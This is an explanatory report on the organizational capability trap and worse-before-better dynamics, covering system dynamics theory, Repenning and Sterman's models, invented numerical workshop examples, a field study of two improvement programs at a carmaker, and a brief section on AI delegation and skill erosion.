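# Worse-before-better dynamics and the organizational capability trap

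## What the claim says and where it comes from

A chemical plant that stops its pumps for planned maintenance produces less that week but more over the following year, because fewer pumps fail. A plant that skips the stop has a good quarter, then more and more breakdowns. Researchers who study organizations call the first plant's path worse-before-better and the second's better-before-worse. The same patterns can appear wherever people can raise today's output by cutting time for training, repair or better methods. Some organizations cut that time, become less able to produce, and then face more pressure to cut it again. Repenning and Sterman (2001) called this condition the capability trap in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*. Both worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management, and they took the title from a remark by an engineer at a car company.

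### The plant as stocks, flows and loops

An example with invented numbers shows the timing. Suppose a plant could run 100 hours a week but loses 20 of them to breakdowns, and so runs for 80. Its managers start spending 5 hours a week on planned maintenance. For 20 weeks breakdowns continue as before, and the plant runs for only 75 hours. Then breakdowns drop to 8 hours a week, and the plant runs for 87. It makes up the 100 lost hours within another 15 weeks, and every extra hour after that is a net gain. If new managers then cancel the maintenance, the plant runs for 92 hours a week for 20 weeks, and 80 from then on. Someone who compared weekly hours just before either decision with those in week 20 after it would conclude that maintenance reduces running time, when in the long run it increases it.

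The lag arises because the condition of the pumps is a stock, a quantity that builds up through inflows and runs down through outflows. Sterman (2001), in *System Dynamics Modeling*, explains the idea with a bathtub. Maintenance and upgrades are the tap, and wear is the drain. If someone turns off the tap, the tub stays nearly full for a while. The plant's output likewise depends on the accumulated condition of its pumps, not on that day's maintenance, so neglect has almost no effect on output at first. Repenning and Sterman call this interval a "grace period", in which supervisors who put off maintenance get extra running time and lower costs before the equipment begins to fail.

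Skills, working procedures and trust are stocks as well. Together with equipment they make up an organization's capability, meaning how much good output an hour of work yields. Output is then a simple product:

output per day = hours worked per day × good units per hour

Working longer hours and improving capability both raise output, but their effects last for different lengths of time. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, a 20 percent longer workweek might raise output by 20 percent, but only while the overtime lasts. A gain in capability raises the output of every later hour, until wear, staff turnover or obsolescence erodes the gain.

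People reason badly about stocks even when they have all the information they need. Sterman reports a test in which graduate students at an elite business school saw a graph of the water flowing into and out of a tub and had to draw the water level over time. Their average score was 46 percent, although the task needs only arithmetic.

The delay varies greatly with the kind of work. Sterman cites a 1988 study of how long firms took to halve a process's defects. This could take a few months for simple processes, such as reducing operator error in a small workshop, but took several years or more for product development. A manager who reviews results once a year would thus see improvement from a pump program but could easily cancel a product-development program that was on course.

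With stocks and delays alone, a bad decision would give a plant one bad year. Feedback loops, or circles of causes, can turn that into a lasting decline. A balancing loop counteracts a change. When output falls short of the target, managers press for more running time, output rises, and the pressure eases as the gap closes, much as a thermostat switches off a heater once the room is warm. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change. When pumps break, mechanics leave planned maintenance to repair them, so more pumps break and more mechanics have to leave. Repenning and Sterman describe this decline in chemical plants that cut maintenance costs after the oil crisis of 1973. The same loop can also improve a plant, because fewer breakdowns free mechanics for planned work, which prevents further breakdowns.

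### Forrester's general claim

This vocabulary belongs to system dynamics, a method of building computer models out of stocks, flows and feedback loops. Jay Forrester, an electrical engineer who had helped develop early digital computers, began it at MIT in 1956. In October 1970 he testified on urban growth before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. His article based on the testimony, *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (Forrester, 1971), appeared in *Technology Review* the following January. In it he listed three characteristics of social systems that mislead the people who try to improve them. The third was a conflict between the short-term and long-term consequences of a policy.

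He stated the first half of the claim more strongly than the second. He wrote that a policy whose benefits show up in the first five to ten years will "usually" leave the system worse off after ten, but only that policies that bring long-run improvement "may initially depress the behavior of the system". On his account, reformers should generally be suspicious of quick gains and ready for possible early losses. His wording doesn't support inferring a later gain from an early loss, since a plainly bad policy also starts with a loss.

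Later in the article, Forrester drops the qualifier and calls opposite short-run and long-run effects simply "the characteristic of systems". When he revised the text in 1995, he kept "usually" and "may" but removed the time limits of five to ten years. Without those limits, the claim applies more widely, because the short run in a factory may last weeks. It is also harder to refute, since any decline, however late, can count in its favor. The original limits had not suited his own examples. In one run of his model of the world economy, he halved the normal birth rate and raised investment by a fifth, and the quality of life rose for 30 years before a pollution crisis struck.

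Forrester said that he had identified these characteristics in his work with companies, in a model of a city, and in the new world model, which linked population, capital investment, natural resources, pollution and agriculture. The company work is the most relevant to organizations. He and his colleagues would go into a firm with a well-known problem, such as a falling market share, ask the people in key positions what they were doing about it, and combine the stated policies in a computer model. In many instances the policies were enough to cause the problem even without adverse market conditions. The supposed remedy made matters worse, and managers responded by applying more of it. This downward spiral already contains much of the idea of the capability trap.

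Forrester had thin evidence for the word "usually". He offered no count of policies that had helped early and harmed late, and he openly said that his models did not come from statistics on past events. He wrote that a model is only as good as the expertise behind it. The computer correctly works out what a set of assumptions implies, but this does not guarantee that the assumptions are true. The firms were also unusual because they were already in severe difficulty. A company whose quick fix had kept working would have had little reason to ask a team from MIT for help.

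His defense was that legislators and managers already act on vague models in their heads, and that a written model at least exposes its assumptions to challenge. That is a good argument for building models, but it doesn't establish how often the short run and the long run conflict. Thirty years later Sterman wrote that high-leverage policies "often" make things worse before they make them better, and that low-leverage policies "often" bring a passing improvement before the problem grows. His "often" is weaker than the 1971 "usually" on quick gains, but stronger than the 1971 "may" on early losses. Sterman too described a general tendency and gave no frequency.

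### Good methods that few firms keep up

Repenning and Sterman arrived at the capability trap through a narrower question, which was why so few companies benefited from improvement methods that had worked elsewhere. American companies spent more than $100 billion on management consultants and training in 1997, a sizeable part of it on learning to run their operations as well as the best firms did. Few of these efforts produced significant results. Repenning and Sterman's main example was Total Quality Management (TQM), a set of methods for finding and removing the causes of defects, which American firms adopted in the 1980s after seeing the success of Japanese manufacturers. Studies had found that companies seriously committed to TQM outperformed their competitors, yet fewer than 10 percent of the Fortune 1000, the largest American companies by revenue, had well-developed programs. In a survey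 of business tools, TQM fell from third most used in 1993 to fourteenth in 1999.

Consultants and business schools had promoted TQM for years, so ignorance cannot explain this, and if the performance studies are right, the method had value. Repenning and Sterman concluded that a firm's choice of method had little to do with the outcome. The trouble came from the effect of an improvement program on an organization with no time to spare. People must attend courses and look for the causes of defects while doing their ordinary work, and the benefits arrive late. Managers see no improvement, decide that the method has failed, and look for another one.

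The puzzle is a little smaller than it looks. Repenning and Sterman say that TQM produces value "when used properly", and firms that use a demanding method properly may well be better run to begin with. Some of TQM's fall in the rankings may also reflect a change of names. The researchers point out that its statistical techniques lived on in "six sigma" programs, and that what companies once called quality circles became high-performance work teams. They first developed their explanation in a study of two initiatives at one large carmaker, and based it on more than a dozen detailed case studies in industries from semiconductors to oil. They saw the same dynamics in almost every organization they studied, which is suggestive, but so few cases can't establish how common the trap is among firms in general.

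Two simulations in their article illustrate the main terms. Both start with the same imaginary process, running steadily. In the first, people move time from improvement to production. Output rises at once, but capability slowly erodes, and the early gain gives way to a larger, lasting loss. This is better-before-worse. In the second, people move time from production to improvement. Output drops at first, then recovers as capability grows and settles at a permanently higher level, which is worse-before-better. Economists call this second pattern a J-curve, after its shape on a graph.

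The capability trap is a self-reinforcing state: pressure for output crowds out investment in capability, the loss of capability lowers output, and lower output raises the pressure. An organization can recover from a single better-before-worse shortcut, but in the trap, the drop in output that follows one shortcut pushes people to take another.

Development economists use "capability trap" for a different problem. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2010), in *Capability Traps*, described states that have very little ability to carry out policies and improve slowly or not at all. At the pace they measured, Haiti or Liberia would need hundreds of years or more to match Singapore. They identified two ways in which such failure persists. Governments copy the outward forms of working institutions, which hides how little works, and reformers give weak administrations tasks they cannot yet handle.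 *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) repeats the diagnosis. The overloading resembles the overwork in Repenning and Sterman's factory, but the factory does produce more for a time, while a ministry in this kind of trap survives by looking reformed.

### Why the idea has reached AI, and what could test it

Writers on AI now apply similar reasoning to delegation, which means letting an AI system do all or part of a task that a person would otherwise do. Delegation can raise output the same day, while any loss of skill is gradual and is hidden by the quality of the AI's work until someone has to manage without the AI. One newsletter, *AI is eating the apprenticeship*, likens giving junior employees' work to AI agents to putting off maintenance. *The generative paradox* (2026) treats expertise as a stock that practice builds and disuse depletes, and presents this as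 a hypothesis that still needs long-term tests. The worse-before-better form is clearest in *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), a mathematical model in which a firm that keeps its less skilled workers engaged in a task gets less done now but has more skilled workers later. The comparison with maintenance may not hold, however, because earlier tools did not always erode skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which students who used calculators got better at mathematics. An organization may also no longer need a skill that AI has taken over reliably and for good, whereas a plant will always need its pumps.

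No single kind of evidence can settle whether the trap is real, because the theory combines several claims: investment lowers output at first, it raises output later, pressure leads people to skip it, and skipping it adds to the pressure. Interviews can show how managers and engineers made their choices and whom they blamed for poor results, though people often tidy up the story of a failed project afterward. Plant records show when the early loss and later gain occurred and how large they were, but not whether the plants that adopted a program would have improved anyway. Statistics on many firms are better for judging how common and how large the effects are, but they reveal little about people's reasons.

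Simulations can show whether the proposed loops would be enough to produce the paths that researchers observe, but a rival model could fit equally well. In laboratory experiments, researchers can control the pressure and the payoffs to test whether people underinvest even when patience would clearly benefit them, though an hour at a computer is a poor substitute for years in a factory. Researchers can also use mathematical models to work out when delegating to AI would reduce people's skill. To find out whether it does in practice, they need trials that take the AI away and measure how well people do unaided, and observations of ordinary work over months or years.

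## The theory: how skipping investment traps an organization

A plant that misses its target needs either more hours of work or more good units from each hour. In their 2001 article, Repenning and Sterman examined how these two remedies interfere with each other. They left out new machines and extra staff because most organizations are reluctant to pay for either. Their model has four loops, named work harder, work smarter, reinvestment and shortcuts.

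### The four loops

In the "work harder" balancing loop, managers respond to a gap between target and output by pressing people to spend more time producing. This pressure can include overtime, higher targets and closer scrutiny by senior managers. At one company, senior vice-presidents reviewed the performance of individual machines on the factory floor, and everyone there understood that the machines had to keep running.

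Work smarter is also a balancing loop, and it starts from the same gap. Managers pay for training, launch an improvement program or let people try out new ideas. Capability rises, output follows, and the gap closes. But the gain comes late and may not come at all, since teams sometimes miss the cause of a fault and new tools sometimes don't help. So when a line that supplies an important customer stops, a manager will probably have the crew restart it and work overtime until the shipment has left, rather than send them on a reliability course.

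Cutting improvement time to get through an emergency is sensible. Repenning and Sterman were more puzzled that managers usually didn't restore that time once the emergency was over. Working harder became the normal way to hit every target.

The number of hours in a week is limited. People under pressure first give up breaks, evenings and weekends. After that, extra production time has to come out of improvement time, and this link creates the reinvestment loop that drives the capability trap. The same loop can also improve an organization, because when capability grows, people meet the target in less time and can put the hours they save into further improvement. The loop's direction depends on where the organization starts and what happens to it. In the successful programs, leaders often reserved the saved time for more improvement. Elsewhere, companies responded to early success by laying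 people off or raising targets, which eliminated the spare time.

Repenning and Sterman added the shortcuts loop to explain why they saw decline so much more often than growth. Moving an hour from improvement to production raises output immediately, but capability falls only later. A software engineer who skips the documentation finishes her task sooner, but when testing turns up bugs weeks or months later, she loses time relearning her own code. During this grace period, output is up and nothing seems wrong, so a manager who judges by results has good reason to make the same cut again. He may also conclude that people had been slacking, which is the self-confirming attribution error. By the time capability has visibly declined, the reinvestment loop is running downward.

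### Removing defects and removing their causes

*Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) described the same trap in more detail. It replaced the single stock of capability with a stock of defects and a stock of process problems, its term for whatever keeps producing defects. A dull cutting tool is a process problem, and every bad part it cuts is a defect. Repairing a part removes only that defect, while sharpening the tool prevents the further defects it would have caused.

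net output = new work − new defects + corrected defects

First-order improvement means getting more usable output from the existing process by working faster, taking shorter breaks or repairing bad parts. Second-order improvement means removing process problems. Neither is ever finished, because tools go dull again and new products bring new problems. An organization can also fall into the trap even if nobody has asked for more output. When defects pile up, people move to repair work, fewer of them look for causes, and defects pile up faster.

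The capability trap has a similar name to the competency trap, an older term for when a firm becomes so good at one activity that trying another doesn't seem worthwhile. A firm in the capability trap never develops that skill.

Repenning and Sterman gave four reasons, taken from research on judgment, why people favor repair over prevention:

- **Salience.** Defective parts sit in a pile on the factory floor, literally in the way, while their cause may lie out of sight inside a machine.
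- **Delay.** Repair and overtime raise output at once, and prevention often lowers it first.
- **Uncertainty.** A supervisor knows roughly what an extra hour of production will yield, but not whether a week of experiments will yield anything.
- **Sunk costs.** The firm has already spent money on the material and labor in a bad part, and its accounts record how much, so people want to recover it. The accounts contain no entry for defects that never occurred.

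Some of this reasoning is sound. Repairing a part makes sense whenever the repair costs less than a new part, regardless of what the firm has already spent on the old one. A supervisor who will change jobs within two years loses nothing by preferring quick and certain results, even if the firm loses by it. Better information might correct a mistake about hidden causes, but it won't sway someone whose boss rewards this month's output.

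Of the four, delay is the one that researchers have measured best. The 1988 study of how long firms took to halve their defects was the work of Arthur Schneiderman, an engineer and manager. In *Origin of Schneiderman's Half-life Method* he recalls a flight home from Japan in 1984, when he passed the time by replotting a Hewlett-Packard affiliate's record of soldering defects on a logarithmic scale. The first three years lay on a straight line. Defects had therefore fallen by the same percentage each month, halving every 3.6 months, and he borrowed the physicists' word "half-life" for that interval:

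defects after t months = starting defects × (1/2)^(t/h), where h is the half-life in months

Later the half-life lengthened to about 8 months. By then most of the remaining causes were in the design of the circuit boards, so the factory team could no longer remove them without the designers' help.

Schneiderman's *The Half-life/Complexity Matrix* sorts the improvement efforts he studied by technical complexity and by organizational complexity, meaning how much a process depends on other departments or firms. The average half-life was 1 month for the simplest processes and 22 months for the most complex. Organizational complexity slowed improvement two to three times as much as technical complexity. With a half-life of 1 month, a year's work removes all but about one in 4,000 defects, but with a half-life of 22 months it removes only 31 percent. A manager must then distinguish that smaller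 gain from the effects of everything else that changed during the year.

These figures are probably closer to the best case than to the typical one. Schneiderman collected the results of exemplary programs, rated complexity partly by judgment, and warned that many organizations improve much more slowly than his half-lives suggest. His longest average is also shorter than the "several years or more" that Repenning and Sterman give for product development. A constant half-life implies that the largest absolute gains come first, so the early loss from an improvement program could be quite short if the process is full of defects and the team soon finds causes it can remove.

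### A worked example with a fixed division of time

The following example, with numbers invented for this report, shows how long the gains and losses can last. Each person in a workshop works 40 hours a week, spending a share w of that time on production and the rest, 1 − w, on improvement. Capability, C, is the number of good units made per hour of production.

weekly output per person = 40 × C × w

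yearly change in C = 0.4 × (1 − w) − 0.2 × C

A year of full-time improvement work would add 0.4 to capability, while wear and forgetting remove a fifth of capability each year. At the start, capability is 0.4, and people spend 80 percent of their time producing and the rest on improvement. The yearly gain and loss are both 0.08, so capability stays constant and output stays at 12.8 units a week.

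Suppose the managers raise improvement time from 20 to 30 percent. Output drops at once to 11.2, then rises as capability climbs toward 0.6. Output is back at 12.8 after about 1.7 years, but the workshop takes about 3.6 years to make up the units it lost. Output eventually settles at 16.8.

If the managers instead cut improvement time to 10 percent, output jumps to 14.4. The grace period lasts about 1.3 years, after which output falls below 12.8 and keeps falling toward 7.2. Cumulative output stays ahead of the original plan for about 2.6 years. A manager who made this cut and left after two years would have produced more than one who had invested, and would leave the successor with falling output.

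More improvement time is not always better, though. Capability eventually settles at 2 × (1 − w), so long-run output is 80 × w × (1 − w), which peaks at 20 units when people divide their time equally between work and improvement. A workshop that spent 80 percent of its time on improvement would make the same 12.8 units as one that spent 20 percent, and cutting that share to 50 percent would raise its output immediately and permanently. Worse-before-better therefore holds only for organizations that invest too little to begin with. Repenning and Sterman believe that most do, but this is an empirical claim that the model can't establish.

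A long-run gain does not always justify the early loss. A firm that expects to drop the product in three years would be right to turn down an investment that takes 3.6 years to pay back.

### A fixed target and the tipping point

So far, the workshop's managers have kept to a fixed division of time, and capability has always settled at a steady level, so there is no trap. Many managers instead keep to an output target and let the division of time adjust. Suppose people now produce for as long as it takes to make 12.8 units a week and spend only the remaining hours on improvement. The share of time they need for production is 12.8 / (40 × C), which rises as capability (C) falls.

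| Capability C | Share of time producing | Yearly gain in C | Yearly loss in C | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 91% | 0.034 | 0.070 | −0.036 |
| 0.40 | 80% | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 64% | 0.144 | 0.100 | +0.044 |
| 1.00 | 32% | 0.272 | 0.200 | +0.072 |
| 1.60 | 20% | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0 |
| 1.80 | 18% | 0.329 | 0.360 | −0.031 |

A capability of 0.4 is now a tipping point. Slightly above it, people have time to improve capability faster than wear reduces it, so it rises to 1.6, where it is stable. Slightly below it, capability declines. Once it falls below 0.32, people cannot make 12.8 units even by producing all week, so improvement stops and capability decays toward zero. A capability of 0.4 was safe when the managers held the division of time fixed. The equipment, skills and output are the same in both cases, so the instability comes from the change in the managers' rule.

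A workshop can cross the tipping point without missing a target. Suppose its capability starts at 0.5, well above the tipping point, and managers then raise the target to 16. People now have to spend 80 percent of the week on production instead of 64. That leaves too little time for improvement, so capability falls and the share of the week needed for production rises. The workshop still produces exactly 16 every week for about 2.5 years, until capability reaches 0.4 and production takes up 100 percent of the week.

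Whether the workshop recovers depends on when the managers restore the old target of 12.8. If they do so after two years, capability is still about 0.43 and slowly recovers. If they wait three years, capability has fallen to 0.36. The workshop then meets the old target for about 11 more months and appears to be out of trouble, but capability keeps falling and output soon drops permanently. To rescue the workshop after three years, the managers would have to lower the target to below about 11.8, which is less than it produced before the episode began.

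No level of capability can sustain a target above 20, because 20 is the most that any division of time yields in the long run. But a strong workshop, with a capability of 1.6, could meet a target of 24 for nearly 20 years before it first fell short.

Repenning and Sterman describe a related reason why people misjudge how far they can cut improvement work. As long as an organization removes problems faster than new ones arise, cutting improvement work only slows its progress. In the workshop, at a capability of 0.8, raising the target from 12.8 to 16 halves the growth of capability. The managers might reasonably infer that they had been doing more improvement work than they needed to. If they then raised the target to 20, capability would start to decline.

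### Tipping points in published models

The 2001 and 2002 articles present the loops as diagrams whose arrows show the direction of each effect but not its strength, so nobody can use them to calculate whether a given organization will recover or collapse. Morrison (2007), in *Insights from Modeling the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, turned the 2002 diagram into equations, leaving out the repair of defects for simplicity. His imaginary plant has 4,000 hours of labor a week. If nobody maintains the process, it deteriorates until 90 percent of the output is defective. With his numbers, the best sustainable division of time puts a little over two thirds of the hours into production.

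Morrison gave the people in his plant complete and immediate knowledge of its current output, defects and productivity, so none of the four biases could mislead them, but the plant could still collapse. When he raised the output target moderately, the plant met it and kept meeting it. When he raised it above the highest sustainable level, output rose at first and then fell well below where it had started. The two cases looked alike in the early weeks. Even in the successful case, when output reached the new target about 14 weeks after the change, process problems were still growing and people had to keep moving hours into production, which a manager who saw only output would have missed.

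He also compared two versions of the plant with identical output. One had few process problems and plenty of time for improvement, while the other made up for a weaker process with more hours of production. The same increase in the target succeeded in the first plant but ruined the second. Spare capability thus works as a reserve, but you can't tell from output figures which plant has it.

Morrison's model shows that the feedback loops can trap people who understand their current situation, provided that they must meet the production target first. It is weaker evidence about human nature, because Morrison assumed that workers know everything about the present but don't plan ahead, and that they always put production before improvement. Someone who could foresee the decline and was free to refuse the target would not fall into the trap.

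In product development, the damage passes from one project to the next. *Past the Tipping Point* (Repenning, Gonçalves and Black, 2001) models a company that designs this year's product while it works out the concept for next year's. If the current design runs into trouble, managers take people off the concept work. Next year's product then reaches the design stage with vague requirements or unproven technology, so it develops more faults. In the model, if the company completes 60 percent of its concept work one year, it completes about 75 percent the next year and nearly all of it the year after. If it completes only 40 percent, it completes about 25 percent the next year and eventually none.

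A single bad year can move a company from the first path to the second. In one simulation, the company recovered from a one-year workload increase of 20 percent but never recovered from one of 25 percent. The more fully a company had committed its people beforehand, the smaller the overload it could survive. These percentages depend on the numbers the modelers chose, so they can't serve as safety limits for a real company. But they show why a manager who has got through several overloads has learned little about whether the company will survive the next one.

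Many firms cut long-term spending to meet quarterly targets and seem none the worse for it, which is odd if the danger is so great. *Making the Numbers?* (Rahmandad, Repenning and Henderson, 2014) tries to explain this. Its equation for capability has the same form as the workshop's, with a gain from effort and a steady loss. Revenue depends on capability, the effort that goes into current sales, and random shocks. The paper varies how strongly managers shift effort into sales when revenue disappoints, on a scale where 0 means they attend only to capability and 2 means they try to make up the entire shortfall.

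When the parameter for how aggressively managers respond is 1 or less, the model has no tipping point, and capability always recovers. Above 1, a tipping point appears, and it moves closer to the firm's normal level of capability as managers respond more aggressively. At 1.5, a firm recovered from a temporary shock that cut revenue by 25 percent but not from one that cut it by 30 percent. As long as capability stayed above the tipping point, chasing the target hardly changed average revenue and made revenue fluctuate less, which investors tend to like.

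This explains how short-term thinking can be harmless for most firms in most years and fatal for a few. Among the simulated firms that pursued their targets most aggressively, the survivors were disproportionately those that had long runs of good luck. They had high capability and steady revenue, and would have looked like models for others to follow. Since real firms that fail drop out of the data, comparing surviving firms could make aggressive cuts look safer than they are.

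### When no early loss need occur

The theory assumes that people have little slack, that capability decays without upkeep, and that the benefits of investment arrive late. The early drop in output depends especially on the lack of slack. Repenning and Sterman note that improvement reduces output only a little if a team can run its experiments on machines that would otherwise stand idle. Suppose that people in the workshop spend 70 percent of the week producing, 20 percent on improvement and 10 percent waiting for parts. They make 11.2 units. If they also use the waiting time for improvement, output never drops and gradually rises to 16.8.

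An organization can also hire people to work on improvement instead of taking time from its existing staff. Output then holds up, and the early loss appears as higher costs. Repenning and Sterman left hiring out because the managers they studied had no authority to expand capacity, but a firm's owners can choose to hire. Where improvement brings results within days, as it may in a simple process, the loss could be too brief to appear in monthly figures.

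The assumption of decay fits some kinds of capability better than others. Pumps wear out and trained people leave, but a better product design may keep its value for years without upkeep. If nothing wore out in the workshop, its managers could stop all improvement and still make 16 units a week indefinitely, giving up future growth but avoiding the trap.

People also learn by producing, but the workshop equations leave this out and let capability grow only when people stop producing. Where practice on the job builds most of the skill, pressure for output does less harm and may even help. The simulation study *The Efficiency Trap in Process Improvement* includes a different kind of learning by doing, in which workers get better at improvement the more of it they do. Its model also has a tipping point. In an organization that has neglected improvement for years, the first attempts would be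 slow and the early loss would last longer, because workers would have had little practice at it.

The fixed target is also an assumption. In the 2002 model it comes from outside, as an order book or a launch date might. Over a longer period, customers leave a plant that keeps delivering late, and the fall in orders could relieve the pressure or leave the plant short of money. Real managers may also notice the decline and change course. The workshop's capability falls to zero only because its managers never do.

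### What would count against the theory

The reinvestment loop can run in either direction, so a researcher can fit the diagram to almost any single history by calling improvement a virtuous cycle and decline a vicious one. To test the theory, a researcher has to compare organizations and say beforehand which of them should do worse.

Repenning and Sterman predict that the trap, and the mistaken blame that goes with it, will be more common where improvement takes longer to produce results, where more other things change in the meantime, and where people and machines are busier. It would count against their theory if fully loaded development departments kept up their improvement work as reliably as factories with quick results and time to spare. It would also count against it if managers who miss their targets generally protected improvement time, since the downward loop depends on their cutting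 it.

The theory's prediction of a delayed decline can be tested only if someone first estimates how fast the equipment wears or the skill fades, and uses that estimate to set a date by which output should have dropped below that of similar plants. Otherwise, if a plant cuts maintenance and is still doing well three years later, a defender of the theory can always reply that the grace period has not yet ended.

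A test of the tipping point would have to show more than lasting damage, because a shortcut can cause that without starting a spiral. In the workshop with a fixed division of time, cutting improvement time leads to a permanent loss, but output settles at a new level. A tipping point implies that if two similar plants have the same target but one starts with slightly higher capability, the gap between them will grow. If such plants usually end up at the same level of capability, managers may still have to choose between output now and output later, but they are not in a trap.

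## Interviews: one success and one failure at a car-parts maker

Repenning and Sterman developed the theory from the field study behind their 2002 paper, so that study could not test it in this way. They wanted to know why one improvement program had succeeded and another had failed in the same division of a large US carmaker. The division designed and made electronic components. Repenning held 64 formal interviews with 56 people, from the executive who had launched both programs to machine operators and design engineers. He asked them to describe what had happened, judge the results and say what they would do differently. He also watched people at work and collected newsletters, training materials and, for the factories, production figures.

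Both programs had ended by then. A team of insiders, including a division vice-president, helped choose them and looked for dramatic successes or failures. The researchers also started studying a third program, but dropped it when they found that it was more about documentation than improvement. The company paid for part of the research.

### The factory program

Before the program, supervisors had to keep every machine and worker busy, and managers judged them daily on units produced per person. Supervisors piled up half-finished parts between machines so that a breakdown at one would not stop the next. In the MIT Sloan podcast interview *Nelson Repenning, PhD ’96*, Repenning recalled doing his dissertation at Ford, where people at the electronics plants boasted of measuring every machine's output on every shift.

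The stocks of parts were expensive and hid faults, because a machine could make a large batch of bad parts before anyone tried to use one. Materials managers sometimes cut the stocks, but then machines ran out of parts and plant managers demanded the stocks back.

A new head of manufacturing, recruited from an electronics firm, had his staff trace one product through a plant. The product took 18 days to get through, and people were adding value to it for only 0.5 percent of that time, or about two hours. Engineers had been trying to cut the time on one machine from 20 seconds to 10. He tried to cut the waiting time instead, and toured the plants asking why parts that had arrived in August were still in the warehouse in May.

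Within a year the pilot plant had cut its cycle time, the time from a part's arrival to the finished product, by more than half. A staff of four then had every plant calculate a new measure:

manufacturing cycle efficiency = time spent adding value / total cycle time

The answer was often below 1 percent. The exercise was useful because people had to walk through the plant and ask whether each step added value. Later, almost every manufacturing engineer and supervisor took a two-day course in managing the flow of work, and almost every operator had training the following year. Between 1988 and 1995, average cycle time fell from about 15 days to less than one. Quality and profit rose. Clearing inventory also freed enough floor space that the division no longer needed two of the five new plants it had planned, which saved hundreds of millions of dollars.

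Repenning and Sterman report no drop in output at the start and say that improvement began almost immediately. The program is therefore good evidence that a factory can get out of the trap, but little evidence that things must first get worse. The first steps may have reduced output very little because there was so much waiting time to remove.

### The product development program

The success earned the executive a promotion to head of the division, and he turned to product development. He wanted a process that would raise the number of completed designs by 50 percent in two years. Projects took more than three years, so at the usual pace even one started on the first day would have missed the deadline. Repenning and Sterman reported in their 2001 article that the company also launched many new projects in anticipation of the gains.

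A task force hired a consultant, studied other companies and drew up the new process. Engineers had started from vague requirements and built one costly prototype after another as the requirements changed. Under the new process, they would settle and freeze the customer's requirements first, then design the product in one pass with a single physical prototype. They would also document every new technology and put it on a "bookshelf", a library of designs that other teams could reuse. Beyond a certain point in a project, the "wall of innovation", they could use only proven technologies from the bookshelf. Senior managers would review each project after each of its six phases.

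The pilot projects went badly. Engineers' computers were too weak to run the new design software, and when better ones arrived, the rest of the organization couldn't use the files they produced. The bookshelf was almost empty because the same projects had to fill it and use it. Engineers on the first pilot relied on unproven technologies and had to redo much of the design late in the project. To meet the schedule, they dropped most of the new method. One said that they "crashed through the wall of innovation and never looked back". Another recalled that his team worked from 7 a.m. to 8 p.m. and on weekends, and that many people worked through the Christmas vacation.

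Few of them objected to the process itself. One engineer called it a good one and hoped to work someday on a project that used it. Incentives were part of the trouble with the bookshelf. When an engineer skipped the documentation, the harm fell on later teams, who had nothing to reuse. Even an engineer who foresaw this had little reason to write the documentation for them.

Accounts differ on how complete the failure was. The head of the division called the program half a success. The executive who ran it thought it had met 80 to 90 percent of its goals for new tools, but less than 20 percent of those for documenting requirements, managing projects and making the process repeatable. None of the engineers Repenning interviewed believed it had materially changed their work.

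### Why one program showed results sooner

Repenning and Sterman attribute the difference mainly to delay. Cycle times in the factories never exceeded a month, so the executive had to keep up his support for only a few months before results appeared. Little else had changed in the meantime, and few people doubted what had caused the improvement. The early gains also freed time for more improvement while the plants still met their targets.

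In product development, the benefits would have taken years to appear even under ideal conditions. By then the technology, the staff, the competition and the organization chart would have changed, so nobody could have said with confidence what the new process had contributed. People judged it by their own experience and rumor. With no early gains, the pressure on engineers never eased. The executive who ran the program imagined the head of the division explaining to the company's president that he had missed his profit target because of a design process that would take five years to introduce fully.

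### The self-confirming attribution error

Managers of the failed program instead blamed the engineers' lack of discipline. One spoke of a "Wild West culture". Another said that Japanese and German engineers were more disciplined than "western" ones, and wasn't sure whether the reason was heredity or society. The engineers blamed a lack of time. The new tasks had been added to their existing work, and in some cases could have doubled it.

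A manager who sees poor results has to decide whether the people or the process is at fault, and the most obvious clues point to the people. A worker's effort comes just before the product, happens in the same place, and rises and falls with output. But a neglected machine or a bad training course may have done its damage months earlier and somewhere else. Psychologists use the term "fundamental attribution error" for the habit of explaining behavior by character rather than circumstances, though they disagree about how fundamental it is and whether it is always an error. In experiments, people were less prone to it when they had considered other explanations, could imagine themselves in the other person's position, or expected to justify their judgment to an authority. Managers in the division were busy, didn't expect ever to do the workers' jobs, and had to account to their superiors for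 output but not for their opinions of the staff.

Repenning and Sterman use a made-up example to show why experience may not correct the mistake. Suppose a department needs six more hours of productive work per person each week, and its managers, who think people are slacking, put pressure on them. People gain two hours by giving up breaks and web-surfing, and take the other four from training and improvement.

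gain in productive time (6 hours) = extra effort (2 hours) + time taken from improvement (4 hours)

The managers see output rise by six hours' worth of work but do not see where the hours came from. They conclude that people had been holding back six hours a week, three times the true figure. When capability declines months later and output falls, they are unlikely to connect the fall with their earlier pressure. They think people are slacking off again and apply more pressure. In this self-confirming attribution error, the managers blame the workers and then take the brief gain from added pressure as proof that they were right.

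The size of the managers' mistake depends on how much slack there really was. If people had been wasting five hours a week and took only one hour from improvement, the managers would be nearly right. If people had only half an hour to spare and took five and a half hours from improvement, the managers would overestimate the slack twelvefold. Output rises by the same amount in both cases, so the evidence misleads managers most when people were already working hardest.

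One project manager said that when his part of a prototype fell behind schedule, his boss made him phone in a report every hour. The team was already working around the clock, and the calls took time away from the work. But the team soon solved the problem, which seemed to show that the boss had been right to step in.

The head of the division had learned the opposite lesson in an earlier job, when he took over a plant whose previous manager had blamed its poor results on one man. He gave the man more responsibility, and the man became one of the best people there. A supervisor likewise attributed the factory program's success to fixing problems instead of looking for someone to punish.

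### Monitoring and the promotion of heroes

Pressure yields less once people have no improvement time left to give up. Managers who still think the staff are lazy may then watch them more closely, which gives people more reason to hide things. Supervisors in the factories built up secret stocks of parts so that a line scheduled for 700 units could run 800 and look fully productive. The extra stock lengthened cycle times and delayed the discovery of faults, and the poor results led to closer scrutiny.

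In product development, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liar's club". Each claimed to be on schedule and hoped someone else would have to admit to a problem first. Managers responded by telling teams they had less time than they really did. By then both sides had good reason to distrust each other, even if the original suspicion of laziness had been wrong. Another company that Repenning and Sterman studied appointed "compliance managers" whose only job was to make engineers follow the new process.

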